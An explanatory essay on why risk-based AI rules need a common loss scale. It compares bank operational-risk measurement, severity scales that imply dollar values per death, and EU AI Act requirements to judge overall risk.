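# What risk-based AI requirements lose without a common loss scale

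## What does a risk-based rule need a loss scale for?

Risk-based regulation imposes stricter demands where the risk is larger. A bank with riskier business, for example, must hold more capital, which is its own money that can absorb losses. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk, puts mandatory requirements on high-risk systems and leaves minimal-risk systems alone. Such rules need a way to tell how large a risk is. Banking has an unusually convenient measure, because a bank's losses come in money. The harms from AI systems can include deaths, stolen money, lost privacy and damaged institutions, and no agreed unit covers them all. A common loss scale would provide one, such as dollars, if a regulator could express every harm under the rule in that unit and add the results.

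### Three losses at a bank

Suppose that in one year a bank loses €3 million to a fraudster, €2 million when a payment system fails and €5 million in a lawsuit brought by customers it misled. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, the international standard for such losses, groups these events as operational risk, though they have almost nothing in common. It defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. The definition includes legal risk.

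Because each loss is measured in euros, the supervisor can add them up to get €10 million, see that the lawsuit cost two and a half times as much as the system failure, and compare this bank with another whose losses were all fraud. The losses also affect how much capital the bank must hold. For all but the smallest banks, the standard multiplies the average yearly operational loss over ten years by 15, so an average of €10 million becomes a "loss component" of €150 million. A euro of fraud adds as much to this figure as a euro of legal damages. If the figure is high for a bank of its size, the bank must hold more capital.

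The Basel list of loss events also includes workplace injuries, discrimination and breaches of privacy, which look much more like the harms people fear from AI. The calculation counts these events by what they cost the bank. An employee's injury is counted as the compensation paid, and the entry for stolen information is qualified by "with monetary loss". All these events fit on one scale because it measures the bank's loss, but the harm to the employee or the customer may be much larger or smaller. A regulator who wants to limit the harm that an AI developer does to other people therefore cannot use the developer's own losses as the scale.

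### Risk as a distribution of losses

Risk, in the AI Act, is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. EU product-safety law, in the text on EUR-Lex (2026), has nearly the same definition. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that "combination" can mean several things. The most straightforward is expected risk, which multiplies the two and sums over events:

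$$\text{Expected risk} = \sum_{E} P(E) \times s(E)$$

Here *E* ranges over the possible harmful events, *P(E)* is the probability of each event, and *s(E)* is its severity. The sum requires a common loss scale because severities in different units cannot be added.

Bank supervisors usually want to know about bad years as well as the average one, so they need a loss distribution, which gives the probability of each possible total loss over a period, usually a year. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely versions of next year for one bank. It loses nothing in 900 of them, €10 million in 80, €100 million in 15 and €1 billion in 5. The expected loss is the average over all 1,000 versions, €7.3 million.

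*Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes value at risk as the minimum loss in a chosen share of worst cases, and expected shortfall as the average loss in those cases. With a share of 1%, the worst cases here are ten years, five with a loss of €1 billion and five with a loss of €100 million. Value at risk is €100 million and expected shortfall is €550 million. If losses in the five worst years were ten times larger, at €10 billion each, value at risk would stay the same, but expected shortfall would rise to €5.05 billion.

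Acerbi and Tasche object to value at risk partly because it doesn't measure how large the losses beyond the threshold are, and partly because the value at risk of two combined portfolios can exceed the sum of their separate values at risk. Expected shortfall never exceeds the sum in this way. Their proof adds the results of the two portfolios within each possible outcome, then sorts the totals from worst to best. Amounts of money can be added like this, but deaths and dollars have no total without a common scale, so nobody can say which ten of the 1,000 years are the worst.

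### What different scales permit

The arithmetic that a set of numbers supports depends on how they were assigned. The psychologist S. S. Stevens explained this in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which still supplies the standard terms. On a nominal scale, the numbers are only labels, like those on football players' shirts, and one can only count how many things carry each label. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, ranks things without fixing how far apart the ranks are. It supports "greater than" comparisons and medians.

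An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Temperatures in Celsius can be averaged, and the differences between them compared, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Sums also depend on which temperature scale is used. Adding 10°C and 10°C gives 20°C, but adding the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 50°F and 50°F, gives 100°F, which is about 38°C. Sums and statements such as "twice as large" are meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Lengths, weights and counts, including counts of deaths, are on ratio scales.

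The test behind this classification is invariance. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates it as a rule to use only statistics whose conclusions stay the same when one legitimate numbering replaces another. Suppose a severity scale has five levels, and system A causes two harms at level 3 while system B causes one at level 1 and one at level 4. A has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the levels only rank harms, they could equally be numbered 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. A would then average 100 and B 500.5, making B look about five times worse.

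This happens with real AI risk ratings. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). "Dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" tied with a mean severity of 3.49, although the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. The levels are far from evenly spaced, since 1 to 99 casualties count as "substantial" and anything above that up to a million deaths counts as "severe". The tie depends on numbering the levels from 1 to 5, and dangerous capabilities would rank higher if the catastrophic level had a large enough number.

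Statisticians have argued about Stevens's scheme ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that using it to decide which analyses to allow ignores decades of work in data analysis. Stevens himself was fairly relaxed about averaging ranks, which he thought often led to useful results. That is a good defence for a researcher looking for patterns, but a weaker one for a regulator who uses the numbers to decide what a company must do or pay. The regulator would have to explain why level 4 counts for exactly twice level 2.

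### Four operations and what they need

Supervisors use risk figures for four purposes that an AI regulator might share, and these purposes require different properties of the loss scale.

Totalling risk across domains, such as adding a model's cyber risk to its biological risk, requires a ratio scale and a single unit. Deaths and dollars are each measured on a ratio scale, but 40 deaths and $3 million can't be added together unless they are converted to the same unit.

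A supervisor gives diversification credit, a cut in the total requirement, because separate risks rarely produce their worst losses together. The credit needs everything that totalling needs, since the supervisor compares a bad year for the whole with the sum of the bad years for the parts. It also needs an estimate of how the losses move together.

A capital-style charge requires a developer to set aside money or another resource in proportion to its measured risk. (Whether AI rules could include such a charge is a separate question.) Twice the risk must bring twice the charge, so the scale needs a true zero. A regulator covering a single domain could use that domain's own unit, such as by charging a fixed amount per expected death. Once it covers a second domain, it needs a common unit to check that equal risks bring equal charges.

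Choosing between safeguards requires slightly less of a loss scale. Suppose one safeguard would do more against cyberattacks, another would do more against biological misuse, and a developer can adopt only one. The choice depends on the difference each would make, so the scale needs no true zero. An interval scale is enough, provided that a step on it means the same in both domains. If one safeguard does better in both domains, a ranking within each is enough. The hard cases are those where each safeguard does better in a different domain, and philosophers disagree about whether people can decide them rationally without a shared unit.

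### The units of AI harm

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists harm domains, meaning classes of harm that regulators handle together. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, is similarly broad. It lists death, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations and serious harm to property or the environment without weighting them.

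| Harm domain | Usual way to describe severity | Kind of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Money lost | Ratio |
| Biological misuse | Deaths or casualties | Ratio |
| Loss of control | No settled unit | None agreed |
| Manipulation and damage to democracy | Words | Ordinal at best |
| Violations of privacy and other rights | Words, occasionally court damages | Mostly ordinal |

Researchers who build quantitative models choose the unit to suit the domain. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say so in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and they measure economic damage from cyber offence in US dollars. They do not claim to cover diffuse risks, such as labour market disruption. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) also use dollars for cyber risk, but call casualties "the natural unit for bio". They chose not to convert deaths into dollars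 because the conversion would need a parameter that people would contest. For automated AI research and development, which could worsen loss of control among other risks, they track the speed of AI progress instead of harm.

Anterola and colleagues nevertheless hold that their cyber and biological estimates share a common measure. California's SB-53 law has one threshold in deaths and another in property damage, and each domain can use the threshold that fits it. This lets a regulator ask the same yes-or-no question in both domains, but it doesn't give a total risk across them or show whether a model just under both thresholds is riskier than a model well over one of them.

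Rights are the hardest case. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission said that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. Yet courts do sometimes award money for violations of rights. Gasiola and colleagues cite a judgment that ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred. They think such awards show that some quantification is possible, but they call the monetary view alien to freedom of expression, democracy and the rule of law. They instead rank interferences with rights by severity, which is enough to sort AI systems into classes but not to add up the interferences.

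### Three obstacles that people confuse

Someone who says that nobody can quantify AI risk may mean that the probabilities are unknown, that the severity of the harm is hard to measure, or that the harms have no shared unit. These are separate problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

The probability of an AI-assisted biological attack, for example, is harder to estimate than the harm. Investigators could count the dead after an attack, but there is hardly any record from which to estimate how often one will happen. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts, in a structured process, for a best guess and a range for each step of a scenario. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) settle for probability bands an order of magnitude wide.

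Severity can be hard to measure even when everyone agrees on the unit. Anterola and colleagues start their cyber model from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. The highest of these figures is about 60 times the lowest. Privacy harm is even harder to measure, because it may consist of a fear of future misuse or of things a person no longer dares to do, and may leave no visible evidence.

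A regulator would need a common loss scale even if it had no probabilities left to estimate and nothing left to measure. Suppose it knew for certain that next year one AI model would cause $4 billion of cyber damage and no deaths, and that another would cause 300 deaths and no other damage. It still could not say which model was riskier, or which developer should face the heavier requirements, until someone had decided how much money a death should count for, and it could not work that out from more data about the two models.

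## How many dollars do AI rules and severity scales treat as equal to a death?

Several AI rules and severity scales list a number of deaths and a sum of money at the same level. If the level marks equal severity, dividing the money by the deaths gives an implied exchange rate. For example, a level reached by either 10 deaths or $50 million implies $5 million per death. Such a rate would determine whether a model that causes 300 deaths is worse than one that causes $4 billion of cyber damage. It is worse only if a death counts for more than about $13.3 million.

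The table below gives the dollars-per-death rate for two severity scales, one company policy and two state laws. The scales are the five levels that Saeri and colleagues gave their expert panel and the six Harm Severity Levels that Wisakanto and colleagues wrote for people assessing AI systems. The policy is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

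California's SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk" from the most advanced models. According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act, in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, set the figures at 100 people and $1 billion. Lawmakers later agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

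Each row uses the lowest figures that reach the level.

| Scale or rule | Level | Deaths | Money | Implied dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Substantial | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| | Severe | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| | Catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | 1 | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| | 2 | 20 | $200 million | $10 million |
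| | 3 | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million |
| | 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million |
| | 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million |
| | 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $800,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands (or grave injuries) | Hundreds of billions | Roughly $100 million |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | 50 (or serious injuries) | $1 billion | $20 million |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Critical harm | 100 (or serious injuries) | $1 billion | $10 million |

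The highest rate is about a thousand times the lowest. For small changes in risk, US regulators use a value of a statistical life somewhat above $10 million. OpenAI's rate could be anywhere from $22 million to $450 million, if "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion to $900 billion. OpenAI and the two states count a badly injured survivor the same as someone who dies.

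At California's rate or OpenAI's, the model that causes 300 deaths is worse than the one that causes $4 billion of damage. At every other rate in the table, the cyber damage is worse. Yet both models get the same classification under each of these documents. Both are "severe" for Saeri and colleagues and level 2 for Wisakanto and colleagues, both exceed the thresholds in the state laws, and neither reaches OpenAI's. The levels are so wide that two harms at the same level can be far from equal. The implied rate comes from comparing the number of deaths and the dollar amount at which each kind of harm moves up a level.

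### The expert survey with the lowest rate

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels by how likely each was within five years. They did this once assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations.

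Deaths and financial losses fall under two of the ten columns in the severity scale. The other eight cover damage to infrastructure, property and the environment; harmful content; discrimination; and losses of rights, democracy and privacy. The catastrophic row lists a million deaths alongside global democratic collapse and a total surveillance state. The scale has no column for harm to animals or AI systems.

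Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The chance was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the centralisation of power and 12.8% for false information. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. No risk fell below 5% in either scenario.

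These are the chances of either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, since both count as catastrophic. If cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, AI would only have to raise that by a fifth for one year to reach the financial threshold. Many people would find that far less alarming than a million deaths.

The $100,000 rate is partly a side effect of a change the team made for a reason unrelated to the value of a life. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion or one million deaths, which implied $10,000 a death. After six experts tested the scale while thinking aloud, the team concluded that $10 billion was too low, because some risks already do more damage than that each year. It raised the figure to $100 billion but left the deaths at one million, which made the implied value of a death ten times higher. The change also left a gap in the scale,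 since a $50 billion loss is too large to be "severe" and too small to be "catastrophic".

Saeri and colleagues warn that the entries at each level may not be equivalent. For example, they suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of one million. They also say that experts may have focused on whichever column was easiest to quantify, and that small changes to the entries could move a risk across the 10% line. They think a proper fix would require a separate Delphi study to agree on the scale.

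One expert thought that, even with mitigations, discrimination by AI systems would cause at least 100 deaths over five years and that its cost would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year. On the study's scale, 100 deaths only just count as severe, but $20 billion a year for five years is $100 billion, the start of the catastrophic level. Two experts who agreed on all the facts could therefore rate this risk one level apart if one used the deaths column and the other used the dollars column. When the study ranks a risk that mainly kills people against one that mainly costs money, the result depends on the scale's thresholds as well as on what the experts believe will happen.

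### A scale that starts from deaths

Wisakanto and colleagues set the death figures first. They started with 21 and multiplied by successive Fibonacci numbers (34, 55, 89 and 144) to get 714, 39,270, about 3.5 million and about 503 million. After rounding, 21 and these four products are where levels 2 to 6 begin. They chose growing multipliers because they expect harms from AI to cascade through society. They then translated the deaths into what they call "isolevels" for other kinds of harm, so they intend the entries at each level to be equally severe.

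Four of the six levels imply exactly $10 million per death. Level 4 lists 40,000 deaths and $40 billion, but $10 million per death would give $400 billion, so the dollar figure appears to be missing a zero. The paper's example of a level 4 harm involves $500 billion in losses, which fits either figure. The unemployment row contains a clearer mistake, because level 4 requires 12 million people out of work for a year or more, while level 5 requires only 15,000.

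The zero would change the risk level an assessor assigns. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a $50 billion loss. If severity level 4 starts at $40 billion, the framework gives this a risk level of 4 on a scale from 0 to 9. If it starts at $400 billion, the same loss falls in severity level 3, and the risk level is 3.

There may be a better reason why Level 6 departs from the pattern. At $10 million each, 500 million deaths would come to $5,000 trillion, which is many times all the wealth in the world, so no financial loss could be that large. A scale can use a fixed rate per death only up to the point where the equivalent financial loss reaches the world's total wealth. The $400 trillion figure may have been chosen because it is near that limit, though no explanation is given.

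In its first four levels, the same table implies that one death is equivalent to about 300 people being unemployed for a year or more. At $10 million a death, each person's unemployment counts as a loss of about $33,000. The examples are harder to convert, because Level 4 includes both the Iraq War and Brexit, and many people would dispute that these were equally severe.

### When "or" sets two separate triggers

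A California legislator could object that SB 53 doesn't put a price on life. The law names two situations that each justify attention, and joining them with "or" doesn't have to mean they are equally bad. An airline that charges extra for a bag over 23 kg or over 158 cm has separate reasons to limit weight and size, and it doesn't need to decide how many centimetres a kilogram is worth.

SB 53's definition has no rule for combining deaths and property damage, which supports reading them as two separate triggers. Suppose an incident kills 40 people and does $900 million in property damage. It reaches neither threshold, but if each death counted as $20 million, the total would be $1.7 billion, well over the dollar threshold.

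The bill's history also supports the reply. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly analysed in committee, used thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion. The version the Assembly was analysing by September 2025 lowered the first threshold to 50 people, and the final law kept the $1 billion. If the thresholds set a price on a death, legislators doubled it from $10 million to $20 million. It seems more likely that they wanted to cover smaller deadly incidents and saw no need to change the dollar threshold.

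The reply works as long as reaching either figure has the same legal consequence and nobody uses the figures for anything else. It fails once someone uses them to weigh one risk against another. The findings at the start of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) come close to this, because they call for developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". To follow this, a developer would need to know whether a risk of 500 deaths calls for more care than an equally likely risk of $5 billion in damage. The two triggers don't provide an answer, and a developer who used their ratio to get one would be adopting the $20 million rate after all.

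OpenAI could make the same reply about its definition of severe harm. A company could also avoid the issue by giving no figures, but then outsiders can't check its judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve AI companies and scored each below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The companies often used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition.

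The reply doesn't work for the two severity scales. Saeri and colleagues compare 24 very different risks by their chance of reaching the same level, and Wisakanto and colleagues use the level to look up a single risk score, whatever the type of harm. Regulators may come to rely on scales like these. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) expect harm severity scales and the method of Wisakanto and colleagues to be widely adopted, though they don't yet recommend any one framework on its own. They think a severity scale could help set uniform standards for intolerable outcomes across several kinds of risk. Such standards would be uniform only if the entries at each level were equally bad.

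### Prices for rights

Both scales also cover harms that have no obvious price, including effects on fundamental rights. The European Commission declined to put a monetary value on those effects when it assessed the AI Act. A February 2021 draft of that assessment (European Commission, 2021) listed "Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as a direct benefit of the law and entered the amount as "Not quantifiable", although regulators often do put a monetary value on safety.

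Courts nevertheless put a monetary value on some of these rights when they award damages. Gasiola and colleagues cite the rights to life, to the integrity of the person and to data protection as examples. The €400 award against the Commission is one such award.

The scale that Saeri and colleagues used gives a figure to compare with that award. Its privacy column rates a breach of up to a million people's identifiable data as "substantial", the same level as a financial loss of up to $100 million or up to 99 casualties. At these upper limits, each person whose data leaks counts for about $100, and one death equals about 10,000 leaked records. If a court awarded €400 to each of a million people, the financial column would rate the €400 million total as "severe", one level above the same breach's rating as a privacy harm.

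The court was deciding what the Commission owed one man for a transfer that had already happened, and others in a large breach might be unable to prove any damage, so the award doesn't show that €400 is a better figure than $100. It also doesn't mean that a regulator should let a developer expose people's data whenever the developer would gain more than €400 a person from it.

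## What happens to total risk when harms have no common unit?

Suppose a developer could release either of two AI models. Forecasters estimate that Model X would cause an average of $400 million of damage and 5 deaths a year, and that Model Y would cause an average of $100 million of damage and 40 deaths. To say which has the lower total risk, a regulator must decide whether 35 more deaths are worse than $300 million more damage.

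If a death counts for *v* million dollars, the total for X is 400 + 5*v* and the total for Y is 100 + 40*v*. These are equal when 35*v* = 300, so X has the lower total only if a death counts for more than about $8.6 million. The table below uses four of the rates that AI rules and severity scales imply.

| Dollars per death | Total for X | Total for Y | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $405 million | $140 million | Y |
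| $10 million | $450 million | $500 million | X |
| $20 million | $500 million | $900 million | X |
| $100 million | $900 million | $4.1 billion | X |

Although the forecasts are the same in every row, X is nearly three times as risky as Y at the lowest rate and less than a quarter as risky at the highest. Better forecasts matter most near the rate at which X and Y are equally risky. At $10 million per death, for example, Y would become the safer release if the estimate of X's damage rose to $460 million.

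### Rankings that need no agreed rate

Some comparisons have the same result at every exchange rate between deaths and dollars. Release W, which would cause $90 million of damage and 4 deaths, does less harm of each kind than X or Y, so its total is lower however much a death counts. Decision theorists call this dominance. It requires only a ranking within each kind of harm, so it also works for harms described in words, such as a "minor" or "serious" intrusion on privacy.

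Dominance becomes rarer as the number of harm domains grows. If a coin toss decided which of two models was safer in each domain, one model would be safer in every domain half the time with two domains, 1 time in 16 with five, and 1 time in 512 with ten. Dominance should be more common among real models, because a more capable model may be more dangerous in several domains at once, and protecting a model from theft reduces several risks together. Releasing nothing dominates nearly every other option, so a regulator who doesn't want to ban every model has to weigh benefits as well as harms, and benefits also come in different units.

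A regulator can rank more options if everyone involved accepts a range of rates for converting deaths into dollars, such as $5 million to $20 million per death. Each option's total rises in a straight line with the rate, so the regulator only has to compare options at the two ends of the range. Release V, with $150 million of damage and 20 deaths, totals $250 million at the low end and $550 million at the high end.

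| Release | Total at $5 million per death | Total at $20 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| V | $250 million | $550 million |
| X | $425 million | $500 million |
| Y | $300 million | $900 million |

V has a lower total than Y at both ends of the range, so it is safer at every rate in between. X has the highest total at one end and the lowest at the other, so it can't be ranked against either. The regulator can rule out Y, but someone still has to choose between V and X.

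Treating unranked releases as equally risky would be a mistake. A regulator that did so might replace V with X, and later X with Y, because it considered each pair equal. It would end up with Y, which is worse than V at every rate it accepts. The ranking also depends on how wide the range of accepted rates is. If the range ran from $100,000 to $100 million, roughly the lowest and highest rates that AI rules and severity scales imply, V and Y would be unranked too.

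### Combining probabilities instead of harms

Probabilities have no unit, and a 1% chance means the same thing in every domain. Suppose that in each of ten domains there is a 1% chance per year of an event that specialists call catastrophic. If the domains are independent, the chance of a year with no catastrophe is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 90.4%. The chance of at least one is therefore

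$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

The domains may well be linked, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year can't exceed 10%, the sum of the ten separate 1% chances. It would be 10% only if no two catastrophes ever happened in the same year, and 1% if all ten always happened together.

These limits are less useful when the individual probabilities are large. The expert panel of Saeri and colleagues gave 18 AI risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years, with the highest at 21.5%. On these estimates, the chance of at least one catastrophe must be between 21.5% and 100%. It would be at least 85% if the risks were independent, but some overlap, such as "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

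*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers eventually set limits on probability multiplied by severity. Until that is practical, it allows a numerical probability for a scenario described in words, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A regulator could combine several such limits as above. The result would be the chance that at least one scenario happens, with no indication of how bad it would be.

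Measuring total risk by the chance of at least one catastrophe can make a dangerous change look like an improvement. Suppose there are ten independent domains, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a developer halves the cyber risk to 0.5% while the biological risk rises to 1.4%. The chance of at least one catastrophe falls slightly, from 9.56% to 9.47%. But if the cyber catastrophe would cost $100 billion and the biological one would kill a million people, the biological one is 100 times worse at $10 million per death. Most people would say total risk had gone up.

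The combined figure also leaves out any harm that falls just short of catastrophic, and it counts a year with three catastrophes the same as a year with one. The average number of catastrophes per year avoids the second problem, but it still treats every catastrophe as equally bad. In the ten-domain example, this average is 0.1 regardless of how the domains are linked.

### How tolerable risks build up

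If a regulator tolerates a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe in each of ten independent domains, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6% a year. If the years are also independent, the chance over a decade is about 63%, and the regulator could have set all ten limits without anyone considering whether that was tolerable.

The total risk allowed also depends on how the rules divide up the domains. The EU's Code of Practice treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as a single domain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has one category for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. If each domain had a 1% risk limit, which neither document sets, chemical and biological weapons could account for up to 1% under the Code and up to 2% under Anthropic's categories.

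Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They also let thresholds measure harm differently in each domain, using economic damage for cyber risks and casualties for biological ones. A developer could stay just below each threshold without anyone comparing the combined harm with the aggregate risk society is willing to accept.

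Small risks also build up across users and over time. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the chance of harm depends heavily on whether the event is defined as "this interaction causes harm" or "some interaction causes harm this year". Suppose one chatbot conversation in ten million leads to a serious injury. A billion conversations a year would then lead to about 100 injuries. Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever definition makes their system look safer.

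Small risks accepted by several developers can also add up to a large one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone will acquire a biological weapon with its system's help. If that means 0.01 percentage points, 100 such releases could add one percentage point.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recognises that the overall risk depends on many developers. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The current version allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly by arguing that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems pose anyway. Every developer could make this argument and be right about its own contribution while the total risk was high.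 As partial protection, the policy still requires Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

A regulator can detect risk building up within a single domain without a common unit. It can add expected deaths from one developer's models to expected deaths from another's, and do the same for dollars, so it could cap the total for each domain across the whole industry. It needs a common unit only to detect risk building up across domains.

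For catastrophes, the regulator could set a limit on their combined probability and divide it among domains. If it wanted at most a 2% yearly chance of any catastrophe, it could allow 0.2% in each of ten domains, and the total would stay within 2% however the domains were linked. But equal shares would make sense only if the catastrophes were about equally bad or if some were much harder to prevent than others. To choose better shares, the regulator would have to compare severities again.

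### Legal duties to judge the total

EU law requires some companies to judge the total even without a common unit. Article 9 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as one that helps judges interpret the law. Under the current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the company providing the system must reduce its risks until both the residual risk from each hazard and "the overall residual risk" are judged acceptable. Residual risk is what remains after the company's safety measures.

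A system must be able to fail this test on total risk even when each separate risk is acceptable, or the second half of the test would be pointless. A company that reported its worst individual rating as the overall rating would miss such a failure, because that rating would be the same whether the system had one risk at that level or ten.

Under Article 9, the total has to include risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but only those that the company can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users technical information. The article requires companies to test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, but it provides no method for combining the results into an overall risk.

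Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in any of the Commission's documents, from the impact assessment for the Act to its 2025 guidelines. General AI standards may not help much either. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most of these standards predate today's general-purpose models and deal with narrow systems. A narrow system is likely to have fewer kinds of harm to combine.

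The Code of Practice applies a similar double test to the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign it must determine whether each systemic risk "and the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. If any of these risks is unacceptable, the company must fix the problem before proceeding and, if necessary, withhold or withdraw the model.

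The Code lets a company rate manipulation as "moderate", describe a biological attack as unlikely but high in impact, and give cyber risk as ranges of probability and of damage in euros. Nobody could add these three estimates together. The Code's measures on estimating and accepting risk contain no rule for combining them, and require each company to describe and justify its own way of judging the total. The company must also send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for each model. Two companies could use different methods and reach different conclusions about the same risks, but officials could at least see why.

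"Overall risk" can be meaningful without arithmetic, since the law often asks for an overall judgement without a formula. A judge who sentences an offender, for example, weighs the harm done against remorse and past convictions without a common unit. But a judge has no stake in the result and a higher court can review the sentence, whereas under the AI Act a company makes the first judgement about its own product. Gasiola and colleagues warn that leaving the method to companies could lead them to understate their risks.

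Anthropic promises "an overall risk assessment" in each of its risk reports, as well as an assessment of each threat, but its policy doesn't specify how to make one. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It rated the risks from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and from sabotage by AI models as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In the summary, it noted that the risk from each threat was low and concluded, "with this in mind", that its work so far passed a cost-benefit test for society.

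Whether several low risks add up to a low total depends on what "low" means. Four risks of 0.1% a year add up to at most 0.4%, which many people would still call low, but four risks of 5% could add up to 20%.

The same report does put sabotage on a common scale with other threats, by measuring how much it raises the chance of the other catastrophes. If sabotage made them 50% more likely, its expected harm would be about half of theirs. This requires no exchange rate between kinds of harm, because only the probability of the harm changes. This method works only for a risk that causes harm through another risk on the list. Anyone adding up the total would also have to avoid counting the same catastrophe twice.

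Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 report that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model, Model 2, than it had been in earlier reports, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its most concrete tests no longer picked up improvements in what its models could do. Readers can't work out from ratings in words how much this extra uncertainty might add, at most, to the chance of a catastrophe. They could if Anthropic rated each threat with a range of probabilities and widened the range for such a model.

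## How did bank regulators add up unlike operational losses?

EU law requires AI companies to judge their overall risk but gives them no method for combining its parts. Bank regulators had one for operational risk, which covers losses as different as embezzlement, discrimination claims and computer failures. Under the Basel II rules of the mid-2000s, a bank could, with its supervisor's approval, use its own statistical model to add up these losses and work out how much capital it needed. The Basel Committee called such models Advanced Measurement Approaches. It later replaced them with a much simpler formula, even though the models measured every loss in money.

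### From single losses to a very bad year

The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), a late version of the rules for these models, divides operational losses into seven event types.

| Event type | An example from the Committee's list |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Embezzlement |
| External fraud | Hacking damage |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Workers' compensation |
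| Clients, products and business practices | Breach of privacy |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters |
| Business disruption and system failures | Power cuts |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Data entry errors |

Banks also sorted losses into eight business lines: corporate finance, trading and sales, retail banking, commercial banking, payment and settlement, agency services, asset management and retail brokerage. The event types and business lines make a grid of 56 cells, such as external fraud in retail banking. Banks did not have to model each cell separately. Of the 42 banks in the Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009), nearly half used 20 or fewer categories and four used more than 1,000.

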